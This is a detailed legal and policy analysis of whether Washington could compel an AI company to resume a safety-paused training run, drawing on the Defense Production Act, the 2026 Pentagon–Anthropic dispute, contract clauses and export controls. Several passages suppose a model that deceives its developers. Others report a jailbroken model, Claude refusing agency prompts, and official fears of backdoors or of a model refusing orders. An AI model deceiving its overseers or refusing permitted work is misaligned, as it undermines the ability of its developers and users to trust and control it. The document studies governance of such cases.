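| What the government orders | Does the product exist? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The current model, ahead of other customers | Yes | Very little |
| Computing capacity | Yes, if the company rents it out | A developer that doesn't rent it out isn't offering that service |
| The current model without limits on its use | Disputed | The limits are part of the service |
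| The latest checkpoint of a stopped model | Yes, but nobody has bought it | The company doesn't supply checkpoints |
| A completed training run | No | The Act may not compel new development |
| A model retrained without safeguards | No | It is a new product, and the order may compel speech |

### Major questions, speech and staff

Even if the Act's wording seemed to cover an order to resume, the company could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an old or ambiguous law gives the executive a vast new power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. He also concedes that Congress plainly wrote the Defense Production Act to direct the economy, which makes the doctrine a weak defense against ordinary priority orders.

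How well this argument would work against an order to finish a training run depends on how large a judge thought the stakes were. The government would describe the order as a single contract with a single supplier, much smaller than tariffs on most of the country's imports. The company would say the government was claiming that a president may compel private research that the researchers believe could cause a catastrophe. If the judge accepted the company's description, Congress's silence on the subject would count heavily against the government.

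A free speech claim would be harder to win. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech and still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

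An order to strip out a model's safeguards might compel the company to express values it rejects, though Rozenshtein calls the question "genuinely unsettled." The company's claim looks weaker if the order is only to finish a training run, since the government wouldn't be telling the company what the model should say. The company could argue that its staff would have to write new code and choose new training material, but a judge following the reasoning in *Corley* might well treat that work as part of a product's function.

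The ban on forced labor protects the staff but does much less for the company. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and federal criminal law forbids obtaining work by threatening serious harm or abusing the legal process. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice let prosecutors treat workers as criminals for taking an advance and then quitting. Title I's power over contracts also excludes employment contracts. So the government could order the company to perform but couldn't order a particular researcher to stay.

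A company can't easily claim this protection for itself. In 1964 the Supreme Court rejected a motel's argument that having to serve Black guests amounted to involuntary servitude. But a paused company would benefit indirectly if the people who understood the training run resigned, because it could then truthfully tell the Pentagon that it could no longer finish the model. If managers encouraged the resignations, prosecutors might call that willful disobedience.

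### The steel seizure of 1952

A president who couldn't rely on the Act might claim that the Constitution gave him the power directly. The main obstacle to that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8 of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Steelworkers were due to strike over pay within hours. The companies sued.

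The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. Being commander in chief in wartime didn't entitle Truman to take private property to keep production going.

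When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the Defense Production Act still gave the president the power to requisition property. His lawyers admitted that the government hadn't met the Act's conditions, and argued that its procedure was too slow for the emergency. Congress let the requisition power expire the next year. A modern president who wanted to seize a training run would therefore have less authority under the Act than Truman did.

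Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted claims of presidential power into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, and his power is at its greatest. A priority order for a model that the company already sells belongs here.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory. The government would probably argue for this category if a court held that the Act didn't cover unfinished models.
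3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, and his power is at its "lowest ebb." Jackson put the steel seizure here.

A paused company would argue that an order to resume belongs in the third category. It could point out that Congress dropped the requisition power in 1953 and excluded employment contracts from Title I. That argument is respectable, but the second category seems at least as likely. Congress considered and rejected plant seizures in 1947, whereas it has never voted on whether a president may order a company to finish training an AI model. Truman also took control of the mills, while an order under Title I would leave the company's managers in charge.

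The litigation also gives an idea of how long a contested order might last. One judge declined to block the seizure on April 9. Another blocked it on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his ruling the same day. The Supreme Court decided the case on June 2, eight weeks after the seizure, and the mills stayed under government control for most of that time. A forced training run could make a lot of progress in eight weeks, so a company that failed to get an early restraining order might win its case only after the model was finished.

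### The reporting duty

The government has formally used the Act on AI developers once, when President Biden imposed a reporting requirement in October 2023. His order relied on Title VII's information-gathering powers and covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold above nearly every model of the time. Developers had to report on their training runs, their test results, who held each model's files, and how those files were protected.

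In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly and have companies disclose training runs planned for the next six months. The rule would have let officials spot a planned run that disappeared from the next report, even if the company hadn't announced a pause. The department hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order.

Republicans had attacked the reporting duty as overreach, and Rozenshtein notes the irony that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then threatened Anthropic with the far more coercive Title I. The reporting duty makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all, but it is poor support for forcing a company to resume, because reporting on a training run is very different from having to carry one out.

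In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) makes the wider complaint that administrations of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense, turning a wartime law into a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention." Many of his examples would involve subsidies, which a paused company has little reason to fear. But if judges and members of Congress come to share his view, they will be less inclined to read Title I broadly.

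### Expiry on December 11

Most of the Act's powers, including those in Title I, will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. An earlier extension had moved the expiration date from January 30 to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On September 2, the president signed a stopgap funding law (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026) that moved it to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026; American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*).

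By November 30, Congress hadn't passed another stopgap funding bill. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds as expecting one that would last until February or March. That would be the obvious bill in which to include another short extension of the Act. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950 and let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, for about ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

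According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add a priority rating to an unrated one during a lapse in the Act. They can arguably still place rated orders under open-ended contracts that already carry a rating. A company that paused in mid-December after a lapse would be safe from a new rated contract, but perhaps not from an order under an old one. The protection might last only a few weeks, and officials could keep threatening to act once Congress renewed the law.

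Congress is also considering a longer renewal. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031, and limit Title I to national emergencies declared by the president, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August. The president could satisfy the new limit by declaring a national emergency himself, but he would have to name one publicly before using Title I against a paused company. The bill's changes to Title I mostly concern when the president may use it and who administers it, so the courts would still have to decide whether he can make a company develop something new.

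## What did the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic show?

In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models, and threatened to override them with the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to a competitor, but it never invoked the Act. This is the closest the US government is known to have come to forcing an AI company to act against its own judgment about safety. But Anthropic hadn't paused anything, and it was willing to keep supplying Claude for nearly everything the Pentagon wanted.

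### Claude's role in the military

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, with a usage policy that allowed more than the commercial one, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin lists these facts as undisputed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

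By February 2026, Claude was the only AI model running in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. The military had used it, through the software company Palantir, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now."

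### What Anthropic refused, and why

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

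Amodei defended the weapons limit by telling officials that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for this work, given the harm a mistake could do. He said Anthropic based this view on its training and testing. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

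The weapons limit resembles a safety pause in that the developer holds back because its own tests make it doubt the model. The surveillance limit is more of a political and moral objection, so officials could more easily dismiss it as the company's attempt to make policy.

The Pentagon saw the dispute as being about who decides how the military uses Claude. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which Axios identifies as the Maduro raid. Amodei denied that Anthropic had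 raised any such concern and told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Michael's point about the phone calls was reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a software supplier to pick up. But Amodei said the two limits had never kept the Pentagon from doing its work, and Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation it supposedly questioned. The dispute was mainly about control over future uses.

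### From the meeting to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday, February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he threatened to either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. As Lin later pointed out, these threats contradict each other, since the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation as a danger to it.

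A senior defense official told Axios that the Act would force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. That goes further than deleting two clauses from a contract, because Anthropic trains some of its safeguards into the model. This part of the threat came closest to demanding new development.

On Wednesday, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin how much they relied on Claude. Axios' *Scoop* described this as a first step toward the designation. Earlier that week, an official had told Axios that removing Claude would be painful and that "we are going to make sure they pay a price." On Thursday, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

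At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and told every company doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. By then, Lawfare reported, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act.

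The government still hadn't ruled out coercion, though. Trump warned Anthropic to be helpful during the phase-out or he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply," with civil and criminal consequences. Hegseth said the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Neither man had to enforce this, because Anthropic also wanted an orderly handover. A company that withdrew a model overnight because it suspected the model of deception could expect the same demand to continue service, at least until the Pentagon had a replacement.

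Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that day, and the Pentagon announced it on March 5.

### Competitors, staff and Congress

Shortly before Hegseth met with Amodei, Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, signing a contract to bring its Grok model into classified systems for "all lawful use." Hours after Friday's ban, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI had sought protections similar to Anthropic's against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but then had to amend its agreements. Altman admitted that he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

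Google was still negotiating in late February. The Pentagon insisted that Google and OpenAI would have to lift their safeguards to get classified contracts, according to Axios. One person familiar with the talks considered Google's Gemini a strong alternative but thought Claude was better for several military purposes, including offensive cyber operations.

In a memo to staff about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater." He apologized for the memo after it leaked, but his complaint raises a fair question about whether the Pentagon gave OpenAI the terms it had refused Anthropic. If it did, the dispute was less about the limits than about how publicly Anthropic had defended them.

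Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in one of the two court cases that followed the dispute. In the other case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating how people could misuse AI. Filing a legal brief is milder than the employee protests that led Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-imagery program, in 2018.

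Defense contractors mostly adjusted. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other suppliers, while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" of a tool meant for technology that foreign adversaries control. A group of former officials, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, wrote to lawmakers to warn of a dangerous precedent. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, also said the decision looked like massive overreach. But the congressional committees that Hegseth notified don't seem to have pressed him. He sent them six identical letters that left out the legally required account of milder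 measures he had considered, and Lin noted in the ruling that Congress didn't ask for more information.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9, one in a federal trial court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The second case had to go straight to the appeals court because the law behind that designation allows a company to challenge an exclusion there within 60 days, according to Hickey (2026) in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

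| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the designation does | Keeps the supplier out of national security systems | Bars the agency's contracts and subcontracts with the supplier |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocked for the time being | April 8: left in force |
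| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by 2–1 |

In California, Anthropic argued that the government had retaliated against its speech, punished it without a hearing and broken procurement law. It won a preliminary injunction in 17 days. Judge Lin suspended the designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from someone else.

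The government's lawyers had already backed away from Hegseth's announced ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told the court contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose such a ban.

Lin went further in her final ruling in August, holding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company due process. She also held that the designation didn't fit section 3252, which covers covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Anthropic lost only its broader claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against some individual agencies.

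Much of Lin's reasoning concerned the Pentagon's changing explanations. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But the government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A week later, Michael wrote only that a future version might contain something harmful. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that any supplier of such software could in theory insert something harmful.

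A court in Washington was less sympathetic to Anthropic. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the second designation but agreed to decide the case quickly (the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). According to the law firm Jones Walker, they acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivering them. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

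The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. He found no First Amendment violation because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

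The two rulings differ partly because the laws are worded differently. A section that covers sabotage by "any person" lets a court avoid asking whether an American company can be an adversary. But the judges also saw the facts differently. Katsas thought the model might refuse orders, while Lin looked at a 2025 incident in which Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

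Lin's account fits the officials' behavior better. A day after designating Anthropic, they told the company that they were close to a deal, which they would hardly have done if they had seriously feared it would sabotage its model. The majority in Washington still had a point on the narrower question of whether the Pentagon must rely on a product that may refuse instructions, and Lin herself thought the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

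In the appeal, outside groups and individuals filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court was not known to have decided by early December. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal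 until the Washington court ruled.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under section 4713, while Lin has ruled against the other designation and the wider ban. If the Washington ruling survives, the Pentagon could use it against a company that pauses, arguing that a supplier willing to withdraw its model on safety grounds might not provide it when needed. That would extend section 4713 in a new way, since announcing a pause is very different from sabotage. Even if a court accepted the argument, the designation would only exclude the company and wouldn't restart any work.

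### What the threats are evidence of

The case for expecting compulsion rests on how readily the Pentagon threatened it. Hegseth gave Anthropic only three days to drop two limits that hadn't blocked any known mission, and warned that he might otherwise use the Act to override them. Officials who issue such threats over hypothetical uses would probably do so if a pause took away a model the military was about to use, because they would have a stronger motive.

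But officials didn't use the Act as they had threatened, even though it would have kept Claude available. Instead, on the eve of a war with Iran, the Pentagon chose a punishment that would eventually deprive it of a model it said it needed. Nobody in the administration is known to have explained why. Doubts about the Act's legal reach may have played a part. xAI's signed contract and the talks with OpenAI may have too, because they meant officials could lose Claude and still have AI in classified systems.

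The Pentagon also needed just a signature from Anthropic to get what it wanted, because the company's two limits existed only in its contracts. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used Claude. Even so, threatening the company with ruin didn't get it to sign. Threats would be even less likely to restart a halted training run, which depends on researchers working willingly.

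Anthropic may have found it easier to hold out than most companies would. It estimated, according to the court record, that the penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. But the injunction soon limited the damage, and more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the ban. A company that had paused its newest model would face similar penalties while earning nothing from that model, and might give in sooner.

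The Pentagon's stated fears would make it awkward to force a company to resume. Michael had warned that the department would be operating a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors, but Lin found almost nothing in the record to support this. A developer that reported signs of deception in its own model would be giving Michael the evidence he lacked. If he meant his warning, he should want that model kept out of military systems. If an official demanded the model anyway, that would show the security argument had been an excuse.

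A pause might also leave the Pentagon with the model it already had. Anthropic can't shut down a copy running on the Pentagon's classified systems, so officials could ignore the company's warning and keep using the model. They would need Anthropic only for later versions, because it can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. A fight over compelled access is therefore less likely at first, but a company's decision to stop using a deceptive model may not protect the people who depend on that model most.

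The government also kept working with Anthropic when it needed the company's help. In April, weeks after the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss Mythos, the model with exceptional hacking ability, and asked for Anthropic's help with cyber defense. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos around the same time. Lin cited this as further evidence that officials didn't believe their own warnings. It also suggests that a company with a uniquely useful model can keep working with some parts of the government while another tries to punish it.

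### If every competitor had refused

OpenAI had wanted similar protections, so a refusal by all the leading companies was possible, though xAI would have had to refuse too. If they had all refused, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that other suppliers had no objections, and a six-month phase-out would have ended with nothing to replace Claude in classified systems.

The Pentagon could have accepted the limits for a while, as it had since it began using Claude. It could have tried running an open-weight model itself, which needs no supplier's cooperation, though Chinese developers make many of the best ones. Or it could have used the Act. A quiet compromise seems the most likely outcome, because the limits had caused so little trouble and Michael was still exchanging contract drafts in March. But an order under the Act would have been much more likely than it actually was, because officials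 would have had no competitor to turn to and Hegseth had already made the threat in front of his senior staff.

If every American company paused development of its next model, the Pentagon would be slightly better off than that, because it could keep using the models it already had. It would feel the loss gradually, as those models aged and foreign ones improved. Officials would have more time than the three days Hegseth gave Anthropic, both to examine the safety evidence and to prepare an order that could survive in court.

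## What pressure can Washington apply through contracts, export controls and ownership stakes?

Washington can penalize a company for a safety pause without ordering it to resume work. It can cancel the company's federal contracts, cut off its foreign users, or put pressure on its board. These measures may persuade the company's leaders to give in, but they don't restart a training run by themselves. A controlling stake would let officials restart the work more directly, but the government doesn't appear to own any part of a frontier AI developer.

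### What the contracts are worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each company may receive much less than $200 million.

Anthropic's two-year contract was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 to the government's penalties. Even if that loss were only $2 billion, a year of the contract would equal at most 5% of it, and a smaller share of total revenue. The same sum is trivial for Google, which earns hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly from advertising.

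Threatening to cancel a $100 million contract is unlikely to sway a company that has shelved its best model, because it has already accepted a bigger loss by giving up expected sales and letting competitors catch up. The threat becomes serious when it also puts the company's business with other customers at risk, as it did after the supply chain risk designation.

A company that withdrew a model it had promised to supply might also be in breach of contract. The usual remedy is money. The agency can end the contract, buy from someone else and try to recover the extra cost, but courts seldom order a supplier to do skilled work against its will. To get that kind of order, the government would probably have to go back to the Defense Production Act.

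### An irrevocable license

Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause doesn't oblige a supplier to build its next model. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing programs, proposed a much longer clause. The law firm Burr & Forman, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, called it the most comprehensive attempt yet to define what AI contractors owe the government.

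GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" until the contract ended. The clause would have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. It would also have overridden any conflicting terms in the supplier's commercial agreements.

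If a company accepted this clause and then found that the model it was supplying was deceptive, the government could argue that an irrevocable license left the company no right to withdraw the model early. The company could still switch off the model if it ran on the company's own servers, and face the legal consequences. But if the model ran on the government's systems, as Claude did in the Pentagon's classified networks, officials could keep using it and cite the license against the company's legal objection.

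Several parts of the draft might seem to require a supplier to keep supplying or improving its models, but none of them clearly does:

- **Successor models.** Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the supplier must make a reasonable effort to let the government try any successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This protects agencies during a changeover but doesn't require the supplier to create a successor.
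- **Continuous improvement.** The supplier must make commercial efforts to get better at detecting and reducing poor performance, bias and illegal output. A company that had stopped a model to find out why it was deceiving people could reasonably claim to be doing this.
- **Retraining.** The ban on refusals does not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

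The draft did not require new development, even though it was so favorable to the government and a senior defense official had recently threatened to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs. It let the government suspend its use of a system until the supplier fixed performance problems, but it gave the supplier no matching right. A company could still have bargained for one, since the draft allowed the two sides to revise the license and the changeover terms in individual orders.

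GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised license covers only the purposes set out in each contract and the features a company sells commercially. It would therefore not cover a model that a company paused before release. Under the revision, suppliers also needn't disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. GSA was still inviting comments on the revision until early August, and the Pentagon can write tougher terms into its own contracts.

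### The annual defense bills

Congress can change these terms through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025. The most relevant ones mainly require planning and testing by the Pentagon.

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for AI contractors and to weigh the standards' benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Section 1533 requires a standard method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. That method isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. An undeployed model that is still being tested doesn't count as a major system, so the deadline wouldn't cover a model whose training the developer had paused.

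Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior defense officials to plan for AI that approaches or reaches AGI, but gives it no power over companies. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must consider how humans could override such systems, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of its report. The report is due January 31, 2027, around the same time as the one from Trump's Super Intelligence Force. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the Pentagon had met the April deadline for setting up the committee.

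Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 9 is probably a better guide to how the Pentagon would react to a pause. In it he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." An official who believes this would be impatient with a company that stopped because of imperfect alignment, but he might buy from another company instead. On June 5, Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors." If that works, a pause by any one company would matter less to them.

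In October, the House and Senate were still reconciling their defense authorization bills for fiscal 2027, both of which would strengthen the government's claim to what its contractors deliver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects that the Pentagon would get "government purpose rights" in all deliverables by default. These rights let the government use the material and share it with other contractors for government work. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would need clear and convincing evidence that it was entitled to them.

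If that rule applied to model weights, the Pentagon might be able to have a competitor maintain a model that the paused company had already delivered. But many AI contracts provide access to a model without delivering its weights, and an unfinished model that the company has kept private isn't a deliverable. The rule would therefore help the government more with an old model than with the one whose training had stopped.

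The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would also require contractors to submit a plan for investing in more production capacity or face limits on payments to shareholders. The Chamber warns that this could drive companies out of defense work. The provision seems designed for manufacturers, and it would hardly affect an AI company that spends all its cash on computing power and pays no dividends.

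Two other proposals would affect what officials know when a company pauses. A bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House bill, would have the Pentagon run exercises on crises involving advanced AI, plan how to work with developers during such crises, and identify gaps in its own legal authority. A company refusing to continue with a deceptive model would be an obvious crisis to rehearse. If officials found they couldn't make the company resume, they might ask Congress for that power.

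### Why export controls reach customers at home

Export controls can cut off a company's domestic users as well as its foreign ones. Foreign nationals also use AI models inside the United States, and a developer may have no quick way to tell who is a citizen. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't filter its users by nationality in real time, so it had to switch both models off for everyone, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

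Froman writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the order even covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can count as an export, so an order like this can interrupt a company's research as well as its sales.

In October, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, agreed in an interview with The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. The interview took place the day after the Super Intelligence Force's first full meeting, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Michael cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of a technology, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice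 Department.

Michael claimed that Anthropic refused to pull back a model that the government knew had been jailbroken (tricked into ignoring its safeguards), and that the company was under export controls within two hours. He also ruled out Anthropic returning to the Pentagon. His warning carries extra weight because he is a vice chair of the force, responsible for the government's relationship with the labs and how they report incidents. A company that paused over signs of deception would probably have to deal with him.

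The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes the warning as applying to companies that don't cooperate with the government. That could include a company that refused to restart a model. But Michael's example was a company that wouldn't hold a model back, so he may have meant only that kind of refusal. He was also skeptical of companies that ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous, and Sacks and Kratsios had said something similar in September. None of the three is reported to have threatened a company for stopping on its own.

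Export controls would be poorly suited to ending a pause. An unreleased model has no customers, so barring its export would not reduce the company's revenue. The Commerce Department would have to restrict the older models that the company still sells, and explain why they had become a security threat just when the company stopped work on a different one. The company could argue in court that the government was punishing it for its decision, much as Anthropic argued in California.

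Export controls on the paused model itself would hinder an official who wanted it finished, because the company's foreign researchers could no longer work on it. Those researchers might include the people trying to find out why the model was deceptive. Export controls could restart the work only if the company gave in to have them lifted.

A company might well give in, though. If the government made the company's main products unavailable for months, the company could lose most of its income while still owing money for data centers and staff. In June, the government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to extra safeguards. But adding safeguards to a finished model is a much easier concession than resuming work on one that the company thinks is deceiving it.

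### The government as a shareholder

The Trump administration has also been buying shares in companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 such companies by November 2026, in industries from chips and critical minerals to quantum computers and nuclear energy. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion and became its largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants that the government had already promised Intel but not yet paid.

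The Pentagon has made similar investments. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) lists stakes of 15% in the critical minerals company MP Materials, 10% in Trilogy Metals and 40% in a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. None of the holdings that Klaassen and Press describe is in a frontier AI developer.

Even a large minority stake wouldn't let officials restart a training run. Shareholders elect a company's directors, who choose its managers, and a holder of 10% can usually be outvoted. When Intel announced its deal, it described the government's stake as passive and said the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. Klaassen still regards the stakes as bids for control. A shareholder that also regulates a company and buys from it has more influence than its votes alone give it.

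A special share can give much more control than its size implies. In 2025 the U.S. government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, including a say over some plant closures, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at an Illinois plant after the administration objected. Officials had used an ownership right to keep work going that a company wanted to stop. An AI safety pause would differ because the company would be stopping for safety rather than business reasons, and resuming would depend on researchers who may think the product is dangerous.

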